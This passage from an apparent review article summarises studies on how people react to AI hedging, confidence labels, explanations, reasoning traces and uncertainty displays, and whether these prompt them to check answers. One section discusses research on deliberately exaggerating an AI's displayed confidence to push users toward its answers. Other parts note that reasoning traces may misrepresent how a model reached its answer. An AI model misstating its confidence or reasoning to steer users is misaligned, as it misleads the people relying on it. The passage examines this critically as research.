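"I'm not sure, but" is a strong hedge, and about 90% of the first-person group said they had noticed the assistant's uncertainty. Milder wording can go unnoticed. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 short exchanges with a medical chatbot, eight in a confident tone and seven in a tentative one. People rated how confident the chatbot sounded on a seven-point scale. The ten accurate replies averaged 5.4 when the tone was confident and 5.3 when it was tentative, while the five inaccurate replies averaged 4.0 and 4.1. The ratings followed the quality of the advice far more than its tone.

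One of the tentative replies told a user with a headache and disturbed vision that "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration." A single "probably" before a reassuring diagnosis doesn't sound very doubtful. 36% of people thought this inaccurate reply was accurate, compared with 27% for the other tentative inaccurate reply and 11% to 22% for the three confident inaccurate ones. Mild wording may have made bad advice more believable. But the replies also differed in topic and content, and one of the confident ones claimed that heartburn is never dangerous, which is easier to spot as wrong. Denecke and Gabarron did not vary tone independently of accuracy, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

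Researchers at UC Irvine (2025) varied only the strength of the opening phrase in a language model's answers, using "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence in the answers rose at each step, but the researchers did not measure whether readers checked them.

A medium level of expressed uncertainty may still work best for other purposes. In *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty* (2025), Xu, Song and Lee had 156 people play Codenames, a game of guessing which words on a board fit a clue, with suggestions from a language model. Medium uncertainty led to more trust, more satisfaction and better performance than high or low uncertainty, regardless of how accurate the model was. This is consistent with the UC Irvine result, because players can enjoy using a model with moderately cautious wording without being more confident in its suggestions.

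The finding is less encouraging for checking than it sounds. A Codenames player, like the judge in a judge-advisor experiment, has nothing to look up. If medium wording raises trust in an inaccurate model as well as an accurate one, a company could please its users by wording every answer that way, without helping them tell which answers to doubt. The chatbot that labels every answer "50%" has the same problem. Xu and colleagues recommend putting accuracy first, especially on difficult tasks or when the AI is weak.

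### Vagueness in place of doubt

A model can also deal with a doubtful detail by making it less specific. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) compared this with several alternatives in an experiment where 148 people read AI-written biographical text and then answered questions. The vague version changed a man's move to Paris in 1950 to a move to another country in the 1950s. Other versions deleted the doubtful details, highlighted them, or highlighted the reliable ones instead. People trusted the AI more when it made doubtful details vaguer or deleted them than when it highlighted anything or left the text unchanged, and they rated the answers' quality no lower.

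Some of that extra trust was deserved, because the researchers had used human fact-checks to find the errors and had reviewed the vague sentences by hand. A chatbot working from its own estimates would make some true details vague and leave some false ones specific. Vague wording also gives readers less to check than a hedge does. "I'm not sure, but he moved to Paris in 1950" gives the reader a reason to check, along with a city and a year to look up, all of which are missing from "another country in the 1950s". A reader who needed to know the city may not realise that the model could have named one. Even pointing out doubt doesn't always make people check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes an on-screen uncertainty display that reduced people's web searches and source checks.

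## The logic puzzle experiment: confidence labels that match the answer and labels that do not

Some systems attach a confidence label to an answer instead of hedging in the text. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond when these labels do or don't match the quality of the advice. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles of moderate to high difficulty, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's answer with a confidence label and could keep their own answer or change it. The labels were Italian for "the system is highly confident", "moderately confident" and "slightly confident".

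The researchers scripted the advice rather than using a real AI, and made it right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. That was still far better than people working alone in a pilot, who got about 26% right. On eight puzzles, the label matched whether the advice was right, with high confidence for right advice and low confidence for wrong advice. On seven, the labels were reversed. The other five had medium labels, to make the AI more believable. Every participant saw all three kinds of puzzle, mixed together.

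Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with matching labels and by 2 points on those with mismatched labels. These figures measure how much participants relied on the advice. Participants could have checked a suggested answer by working through the puzzle with it, but Fregosi and colleagues recorded only the participants' answers, their confidence and how useful they found the advice.

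### Two odds ratios from one puzzle

In an invented example, a puzzle asks for the next number after 2, 6, 12, 20. The answer is 30, because the gaps grow by two each time. If Carla answers 30 but switches to 28 after the AI recommends it with high confidence, the researchers count this as automation bias, which means giving up a right answer for wrong advice. If Dario answers 28 and keeps that answer after the AI recommends 30 with low confidence, they call it conservatism bias, which means rejecting right advice and keeping a wrong answer.

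Each measure compares the harmful choice with the good choice that the same person could have made:

automation bias = odds(gave up a right answer for wrong advice) / odds(kept a right answer despite wrong advice)

conservatism bias = odds(kept a wrong answer despite right advice) / odds(gave up a wrong answer for right advice)

If something happens in a share p of responses, its odds are p / (1 − p). A ratio of 1 means the harmful and the good choice were equally common.

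For automation bias, the ratio was 0.14 with matching labels and 0.46 with mismatched ones. Few people solved a puzzle alone, so keeping a right answer and giving one up were both rare, and the ratio can be read roughly as a count. For every 100 people who kept a right answer against wrong advice, roughly 14 gave theirs up when the label showed low confidence and 46 when it showed high confidence.

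For conservatism bias, the ratio was 0.54 with matching labels and 6.29 with mismatched ones. Odds ratios exaggerate differences between common events, so this nearly twelvefold increase overstates how much more often people rejected right advice. Suppose that in 100 responses to puzzles with matching labels, 14 people kept a wrong answer against right advice and 23 switched. The ratio is (14/86) / (23/77), or about 0.55. If 35 kept a wrong answer and 8 switched in 100 responses with mismatched labels, it is (35/65) / (8/92), or about 6.2. Both are close to the reported figures, yet the share of people rejecting right advice would rise only from 38% to 81%, which is still a large effect.

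The automation bias ratios for all low labels and all high labels were necessarily also 0.14 and 0.46, because wrong advice with a matching label is wrong advice with a low label. The experiment therefore shows that people tended to follow the labels, which helped on the puzzles where the labels were correct.

### Labels that give the answer away

In this experiment, "calibrated" meant high confidence whenever the advice was right and low confidence whenever it was wrong. The labels had perfect discrimination, like Marvin's phrases in the matched version of the capital cities game. A model that could label its answers this way could withhold all the wrong ones, but a model calibrated in the usual sense will be wrong on some of its confident answers.

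Consider a model whose "high" answers are right 85% of the time and whose "low" answers are right 55% of the time. If its users know what the labels mean, it is perfectly calibrated. Over 200 answers, half with each label, it gives 85 right answers marked "high" and 45 wrong ones marked "low". Fregosi and colleagues would count those 130 as calibrated and the other 70 as miscalibrated. Weighting their two results by these shares gives a gain of

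0.65 × 20 + 0.35 × 2 ≈ 14 points.

This estimate is rough, partly because it depends on the model's accuracy, which is 70%. More accurate advice would raise the gain whatever the labels. But at a given accuracy, a 20-point gain is closer to the upper limit than to what a real calibrated model would deliver. People might gain more if every label were correct and they had time to learn that. These participants saw almost as many mismatched labels as matching ones, so they had little reason to trust any.

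A calibrated label can also mislead people who treat "low" as "reject". Someone who solves 26% of puzzles alone should accept even the "low" answers, which are right twice as often as their own. They would get 70% of puzzles right by accepting every answer, but only about 56% by accepting the "high" answers and using their own for the rest. The labels are more useful to someone who can check answers, if checking is worthwhile for "low" answers, which have a 45% chance of error, but not for "high" ones, which have a 15% chance. The museum visitor should check both kinds of answer when a search takes two minutes, but only the "low" ones when it takes ten.

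The design has other weaknesses. All participants saw the puzzles in the same order, with the same advice and label on each, so a wrong answer with a high label may have been tempting for reasons unrelated to the label. Such differences between puzzles may explain why the automation bias ratio was lower for medium labels (0.07) than for low labels (0.14), although medium confidence should have made wrong advice more persuasive. The researchers also kept wrong advice and mismatched labels out of the first three puzzles so that participants would not lose trust early.

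Fregosi and colleagues recommend random ordering and probabilistic calibration for future studies. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) used probabilistic calibration in *Adjust for Trust*. Their program draws a confidence between 50% and 95% and then makes the answer right with that probability, so answers marked 85% are wrong 15% of the time. Doctors using the assistant still accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high, compared with 8% when their trust was lower.

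### Why discrimination matters beyond calibration

*Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) is a better guide to the value of realistic labels, because its experiment varied the AI's discrimination, or how well its confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones, in steps. In the experiment, 110 people watched three-second animations of coloured dots and judged which of four colours was most common. They then saw an AI's answer with a confidence score and could revise their own. The researchers measured discrimination by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores are uninformative, and 1 means they separate right from wrong perfectly.

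| AI's accuracy | AI's discrimination (AUC) | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The model with 85% and 55% labels has an AUC of about 0.68. In this experiment, people gained 10 points from the AI with uninformative scores, 14 from the AI with an AUC of 0.76 and 25 from the AI with near-perfect scores. Labels with an AUC of about 0.68 might therefore add three or four points to the gain from the advice alone, whereas near-perfect labels added 15. Each group had only 21 to 23 people, so the smaller differences are imprecise.

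The AI in the last row was the least accurate, yet people did better with it than with three of the other four. They could take its answer when its confidence was high and use their own when it was low. This works only if people have some ability of their own or another source to check. According to Li and Steyvers's mathematical model, someone who is only guessing should always follow the AI, so the AI's discrimination makes no difference.

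Fixing calibration does not produce these gains, because showing "70%" instead of an overconfident "90%" leaves the answers in the same order of confidence. Li and Steyvers point out in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making* that developers can often correct calibration afterwards, but improving discrimination is hard without modifying the model.

### The case for exaggerated confidence

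If people underuse good advice, making it sound more certain than it is could improve their decisions. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this with two-option questions about the period of a painting, the city in a photo, whether an online comment was sarcastic, and a person's income level. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw the advice on the same scale and could then move their marker. The "AI" was actually the average response of earlier participants, which was right 78% to 90% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 64% to 73% for individuals.

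This advice was roughly calibrated, but people moved their marker only about half the time. The researchers trained a model to predict how people respond to advice, then used it to find the change in displayed confidence that would most improve people's final answers. That change exaggerated the confidence, so that even a slight preference for one answer appeared as a fairly confident one.

The researchers then randomly assigned new participants to see either the original or the exaggerated confidence. Accuracy improved more with the exaggerated confidence on nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with British participants, exaggeration raised final accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities.

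The paintings show why this can work. People alone were right 64% of the time and the AI 90%, so copying every answer would have gained them 26 points. The first group of participants, who saw the original confidence, gained 12. If the person's errors and the AI's are independent, only the AI is right in 0.90 × 0.36, or 32%, of cases, and only the person is right in 0.10 × 0.64, or 6%. The AI is therefore right in about 84% of disagreements, and anything that pushes people towards its answers will correct far more of theirs than it spoils. For sarcasm, where the AI's accuracy was 78% and people's was 73%, the same calculation gives only about 57%. If the AI were less accurate than the person, the same push would spoil more answers than it corrected.

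Fregosi and colleagues reasonably object that miscalibrated confidence could worsen both biases when stakes are high or the task is demanding, but their experiment hardly tests this. Their mismatched labels marked wrong answers as high confidence and right answers as low. Vodrahalli and colleagues instead raised confidence for every answer and kept the order. This made the confidence less calibrated but preserved discrimination, since answers more likely to be right still had higher confidence.

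A closer test gives less support to exaggerating an AI's confidence. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had 126 people identify cities in photos with an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its displayed confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Accuracy rose by 6.5 points with the underconfident AI, 11.9 with the calibrated one and 7.2 with the overconfident one. People alone were right about 65% of the time on these photos, so there was little to gain from pushing them towards the AI. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised its overconfidence.

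In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants about the miscalibration and gave them feedback during practice. Most now recognised the overconfidence, and participants accepted wrong advice less often. But they also rejected correct advice more often, and their accuracy gain of 8.0 points did not differ significantly from before. Warning people that an AI is overconfident can apparently make them distrust its answers as well as its stated confidence.

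The benefit of exaggeration may also fade. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave no feedback on individual questions and did not study how people adapt. For this reason, Dhuliawala and colleagues see no contradiction between the earlier result and their own finding that a few confident errors reduced both trust and performance. Participants in Li and Steyvers's 50-round experiment learned to correct for steady overconfidence, so users who receive feedback might eventually discount the exaggeration too.

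Exaggerating an AI's accuracy can discourage useful checking, a harm these experiments could not measure because they only asked people to choose between their own judgement and the AI's. For example, a museum chatbot that is right 90% of the time but displays 98% would lead visitors to skip a worthwhile check. The result is good evidence that people underuse accurate advice, but it does little to justify misstating how accurate the advice is. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead users and say it is not suitable for practical use.

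There may be an honest way to get some of the same benefit. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews the dispute and cites another experiment in which confidence scores helped people equally whether or not the scores were calibrated. One explanation it discusses is that people often know things the AI does not. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proves that, in some situations, even a perfectly rational person cannot always make the best decision from calibrated confidence.

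Suppose an AI labels 100 diagnoses "70%" confident, and 70 are right. For 40 of the patients, the doctor found something in the examination that points firmly to a different diagnosis, and the AI is right about only 16 of them. It is right about 54 of the other 60. The 70% label is calibrated across all 100 patients, but it is far too high for the first group and too low for the second. The proposed remedy is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the doctor's confidence, so that it shows 40% for the first group and 90% for the second.

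## Longer explanations and visible reasoning: being convinced without being better informed

Most chatbot answers come without a confidence label, so readers have to judge from the text how likely an answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people do this. In the study, 301 people each saw 40 questions with a language model's answers, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions in a few words. The researchers picked questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the answers were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

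Readers did not see the model's own confidence, which the researchers took from the probability it assigned to its answer. They compared this figure with readers' estimates on discrimination, using AUC as in the dot experiment, and on calibration. To measure calibration, they grouped similar estimates into bins and calculated

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of all estimates in the bin) × |average estimate − share of answers that were right|.

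If readers rate 100 answers at about 80% and 55 are right, the error in that bin is 0.25.

| | Model's own confidence | Readers, default explanation | Readers, wording matched to the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Calibration error, PaLM2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Discrimination (AUC), GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
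| Discrimination (AUC), PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Discrimination (AUC), GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

When one answer was right and another wrong, the model's confidence was higher for the right one at least three times in four, while readers' estimates were higher for it about six times in ten, not much better than chance. On the exam questions, readers mostly overestimated the models. On the trivia questions, they were almost as well calibrated as GPT-4o, but poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

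### Adding length

The second experiment in the UC Irvine study, which produced the result on opening phrases, also varied the length of the explanations. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest replies, about nine words long, gave no reasons, as in "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Readers were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and more confident still when the explanations were long.

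The extra text did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with replies that gave no reasons, and the data were about four times as likely if length made no difference to discrimination as if it did. In the rule for when a check is worthwhile, longer explanations lowered readers' estimate of the chance of error for wrong answers as well as right ones.

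Both AUC figures are low partly because of the design. Every question appeared with every opening phrase, so "I am sure" was as likely to introduce a wrong answer as a right one. This may have hidden some benefit from the longer explanations. The rest of the explanation also varied with the phrase, because the researchers asked the model to explain why it was or wasn't sure. In one short "not sure" explanation, the model ended by recommending a different answer.

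The last column of the table includes only the responses in which the phrase matched the model's confidence. Readers' discrimination was better for these responses, but the figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the cut-offs for each phrase using the same data. For GPT-3.5, the average AUC over all the cut-offs they tried was 0.65 rather than 0.69. Matched wording did not make people's own answers to the exam questions more accurate. They had little knowledge of their own to draw on, and when they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

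### Explanations, links and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people had some means of checking the AI's answers. The 308 participants each answered eight two-choice factual questions, after seeing a reply to each from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Replies came with a one-paragraph explanation, three links, both or neither, and every participant saw all four combinations. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web.

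| Share who gave Theta's answer | Answer only | Explanation | Links | Explanation and links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Links raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones. Without explanations or links, people agreed with more wrong answers than right ones, because the wrong answers were unusually tempting. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right.

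Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta gave a wrong answer without links, 65% of people wanted to ask one if there was no explanation, compared with 28% if there was. Asking Theta again could have exposed an error, though it would not be verification because it means consulting the same source. People also opened links slightly less often when there was an explanation, but this difference could be due to chance. Most people (189 of the 308) never opened a link.

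Which format is best depends on how accurate the AI is. When half of Theta's answers were wrong, people were right 44.5% of the time with the answer alone, 48% with an explanation, 53% with links and 51.5% with both. If Theta were right 90% of the time and people reacted in the same way, the figures would be about 63%, 72%, 69% and 74% respectively. An explanation that persuades people whether or not the answer is right is therefore useful when nearly all the answers are right. However, with an explanation and no links, people would still accept 83% of the wrong answers.

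Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. In one, Theta wrongly answered that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. People agreed with these answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The researchers did not plant the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed in other ways. Even if the contradictions did reduce agreement, most people still missed or ignored an error that they could have found by dividing one number by another.

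### Showing the reasoning

Many current models write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Companies often show users this trace or a summary of it. A trace could help readers find the step that went wrong, or it could simply look convincing. It may also be a poor record of how the model reached its answer.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared traces with other formats, using maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited 125 high-school graduates who could follow the subject matter but were unlikely to solve the problems, and randomly assigned 25 to each of five formats. Each person judged whether the AI's answers to eight problems were right, when four were wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

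| What people saw with the problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers regardless of whether they are right, but their own figures support this only weakly. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so they helped. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, but by only four points. The researchers define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. That share was highest, at 47%, when people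 saw the answer alone, and was 41% to 44% for the other formats.

Showing arguments for and against the answer lowered acceptance of wrong answers by seven points, the best result. The idea is promising because a reader who sees the case against an answer has something specific to look for. But each acceptance rate is based on only about 100 judgements, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

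Readers' ratings of the traces are better evidence that a trace can mislead. Readers who found a trace helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer accepted 87% of answers and judged 56% correctly, while those who found it unhelpful accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so a confusing trace was a useful warning. A company that tidied up its traces could remove that warning without improving the answers. Readers also rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer more often than they did the trace (83% of ratings, against 56.5%), although a different model had written the argument afterwards.

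### Errors and tone inside the reasoning

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) showed 800 people one case each, consisting of a picture, a short description of a social situation, and a model's step-by-step judgement of whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They also varied the tone by swapping a few words, such as "perhaps" for "definitely".

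Participants first said whether the reasoning contained an error. They reported an error in 69% of cases with a contradiction and 66% with an invented detail, but only 39% with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of cases where the reasoning was sound. A reader can find a contradiction by reading the text closely, and an invented detail by comparing the text with the picture. To notice a missing step, they have to work out what should have been there. This matters because missing steps were also the most common flaw in reasoning that six real models produced for similar cases, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of the examples.

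| Tone of the reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1 to 7) | Trust in the system (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

A confident tone made people report fewer errors but had no significant effect on agreement or trust. Measuring only agreement or trust would therefore have missed the effect of tone. Asking about errors comes closer to measuring whether people check answers, but it also prompted them to look for a mistake, and chatbot users seldom get that prompt.

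Some of the drop in reported errors may reflect fewer false alarms rather than less vigilance. The three tone figures average about 46%, well below the 58% average for flawed reasoning, so they evidently include people who saw sound reasoning, for whom reporting an error was a mistake. But tone had the largest effect on reasoning with missing steps, where people were right to report an error and already found it hardest to do so.

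People who missed a flaw trusted the system about as much as those who saw sound reasoning (3.12 out of 7, against 3.23). People who reported a flaw trusted it much less (1.99). Spotting errors may lower trust, but the reverse is also possible, because someone who dislikes the verdict has more reason to look for faults in the argument.

### Information, ease of reading and apparent effort

A long, polished answer can give readers more information, be easier to read, and look as though more work went into it. Of these, only the extra information can justify greater confidence in the answer. Most of these experiments changed more than one of these features at a time. The longer explanations that Steyvers and colleagues used added reasons as well as words, and so did Theta's explanations. A trace and its summary differ in all three features. Park and colleagues isolated tone, which is a matter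 of expressed confidence.

The closest test of apparent effort is a hiring experiment in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025). In the experiment, 752 people predicted whether job candidates would be hired, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation, and earned 7.5 cents per correct decision. One group saw only the message "AI is thinking" before the recommendation, another saw one line of reasoning that led to it, and a third saw three lines, all supporting the same conclusion. All three groups therefore knew that the AI had reasoned.

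In the second half of the experiment, participants also saw a personality rating for each candidate, which they knew the AI did not have. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time without visible reasoning, 81.3% with one line of reasoning and 81.7% with three. The rating improved people's accuracy by 18.2 points without visible reasoning, but by only 16.2 points with one line and 15.0 with three. One line of reasoning made people rely less on the information only they had, and three lines made little further difference. This conflicts with the length effect that Steyvers and colleagues found, perhaps because the longer explanations in that study added new reasons, or because people in the hiring task had already committed to an answer.

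In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025) studied ease of reading by keeping the text fixed and changing how it appeared on the screen. They asked 297 people to imagine writing with an AI tool whose text appeared at 160, 600 or 6,000 words per minute, or at 600 words per minute in backwards or random order. Readers found 600 words per minute in normal order the most comfortable and rated the writing highest at that speed. The effect was small, explaining about 2% of the variation in perceived quality, but the researchers had expected none. Readers also found the tool less trustworthy when its text appeared backwards or in random order.

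Even this experiment doesn't fully separate ease from effort, since some readers took slow typing as a sign of thought. One said the slow typing gave the illusion that the computer was using more power and so would be more accurate. The texts were stories and business messages, and readers had no facts to check.

There is even less direct evidence on formatting. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed 137,113 comparisons from a French site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Each additional standard deviation of bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning, after adjusting for which model wrote the answer and for other formatting. But answers with more bold text may also have better-organised content, and votes don't show whether people checked the answers.

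An editing experiment comes closer to measuring scrutiny. Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, paid researchers to revise abstracts for an imaginary conference. When the researchers didn't know who had written an abstract, they made fewer changes to AI-written ones, often because they found them more readable. This could mean that polished writing discourages scrutiny, or that the text needed less work. Reviewers were no less likely to accept the AI-written abstracts after editing, which favours the second explanation.

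There is more theory than data on whether fluent writing reduces checking. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) argues that readers still assume fluent text takes effort to produce, although AI has removed most of that effort. *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026) describes a "fluency illusion" in health advice, in which good prose suggests authority and people then act without checking, but this account is based on what patients and doctors said rather than on a test. None of these studies kept an answer's facts fixed, varied only how polished the writing was, and counted how many people looked something up.

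### When an explanation makes an error cheap to find

The best argument for explanations is that they can make checking quicker or more thorough. A chatbot might support its claim that a museum opens on Mondays by saying that large museums usually do. This is easy to believe but doesn't help the visitor check. If the chatbot instead quotes the line from the museum's website that gives Monday's hours, the visitor can check the claim against it in seconds. The precise descriptions in the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues probably helped in the same way. Incentives matter too, and *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier research in which people relied less on wrong advice when checking was more worthwhile.

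In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested three aids to checking AI answers. Their 162 participants judged whether an AI had correctly extracted details, such as where a study took place, from news articles about threatened animals. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third had an explanation from a language model. About 70% of the AI's answers were right. The researchers reported how many answers people accepted and how many they judged correctly, and the last two rows below are calculated from those figures.

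| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The explanation was the quickest aid, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people with the explanation accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Under the rule for when to check, more checks are worthwhile when c / d, the time a check takes divided by the share of errors it finds, is lower. This ratio is about 62 seconds for the full article, 41 for the paragraphs and 63 for the explanation. The explanation saved time, but people using it missed so many errors that its ratio was no better than the full article's.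 The paragraphs had the best ratio, although they also led people to reject more right answers, which the rule does not take into account.

The comparison was unfair to the explanation because Irons and colleagues told the model to justify the answer even when it was wrong, while telling participants that a different AI would say whether it thought the answer was correct. An AI free to disagree might have done better. They also excluded responses from people who hadn't opened the aid often enough, so the results show how well people check with each aid, not how many would bother to open it. For answers that were lists or summaries, people with the full article judged more accurately than those with the explanation. The extracted paragraphs may also have lost some of their advantage on these answers, because an extract can leave out the sentence that shows the answer is incomplete.

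## Uncertainty displays, citations and forced pauses: interfaces meant to prompt checking

Designers can also add a score, coloured highlighting, a link or a delay to an answer without changing its text. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang tested how people respond when they can see which parts of an answer are uncertain. They gave 192 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Half of the answers were wrong. Everyone could open the links in an answer or use a Google search panel next to it, and the researchers logged both.

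One group saw no uncertainty scores. The other groups saw the same answers with a score for the whole answer, each reasoning step, or each word.

### Three kinds of uncertainty score

For the whole-answer score, the researchers asked the model to give a percentage with its answer and displayed that percentage as a red bar. For the step scores, the model split its answer into a central claim and arguments for or against it, and gave each a percentage. The researchers adjusted these percentages with a published method and displayed the claim and arguments as a diagram.

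The word scores came from the model's internal probabilities. A model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. For each word, the researchers calculated

uncertainty = 1 − exp(average of log p over the word's tokens),

where p is the probability of a token. Suppose the model writes a drug's name in three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The exponential of the average log is 0.71, so the name's uncertainty is 29%. More uncertain words had darker red shading, and people could set a threshold to hide the lighter shading.

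A word's probability measures how predictable the word was, not how likely the statement is to be true. "Large" can get a high uncertainty score because "big" would have fit equally well, and a common misconception can get a low score because its wording is highly predictable. The researchers did not test how well any of the scores separated right answers from wrong ones.

### More agreement, fewer clicks

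| | No scores | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Gave the correct answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Clicked a link | 55.7% | no significant change | 31.8% | no significant change |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | no significant change | 24.7% | no significant change |
| Reported relying on the AI | 67.5% | 64.7% | 74.3% | 63.5% |
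| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

Word-level shading raised people's agreement with wrong answers (from 51.7% to 57.3%) about as much as with right ones (from 82.7% to 88.6%), so it did not make them more accurate. Most words in fluent prose are predictable, so most of an answer was unshaded, which may have looked reassuring. Some participants used the shading to decide what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

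Step scores left agreement unchanged but reduced both link clicks and searches.

However, the paper reports link clicks inconsistently. For people who saw step scores, its text gives link-click rates of 11.8% when the AI was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, while its table gives 20.2% and 36.6%. The AI was right on half of the questions, so the two rates should average about 31.8%, the overall rate. The table's rates average 28.4% and the text's average 16.1%, so the table is more likely to be correct. The table also gives one link-click rate a confidence interval that reaches 103%, which is impossible for a share of questions. The figures may instead be clicks per 100 questions, so that someone who opened three links on one question counts three times. On either reading, people with step scores clicked about 43% less and searched about 28% less.

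According to the same table, link clicks roughly halved for both right and wrong answers. Searches fell mainly for right answers and stayed at about 32 per 100 questions for wrong ones, close to the 33 in the group without scores. Step scores may therefore have helped people save their searches for the answers that needed them. In their own reports, however, people with step scores said they had used a web search for 39% of wrong answers, compared with 57% in the group without scores.

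Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the step scores as a form of "internal verification" in place of outside sources. This would explain why they clicked less and were more likely to report relying on the AI. But the scores came from the same model as the answer, and a model that has learned a false fact can state that fact and give it a low uncertainty score.

The diagram itself may also have reduced clicks. Only the step scores came with a new layout of the reasoning, and one participant did no checking because the tool seemed to "summarize all key information". The researchers did not test a diagram without scores, which could have separated the two explanations. It is also unclear whether step scores made people more confident in the AI. In the main analysis, this confidence was slightly lower with step scores than with none (3.44 out of 5, against 3.58), but in a later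 analysis in the same paper it was higher (3.52, against 3.24). In both analyses, people with step scores were less confident in their own answers.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so the reduced checking seems to have done little harm. But checking was not very effective on these questions. People who weren't shown scores clicked and searched more, yet they still accepted about half of the wrong answers. One participant reported verifying everything carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of the questions right. The same drop in checking would do more harm on questions that a quick search can settle.

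### Highlighting that helped people catch errors

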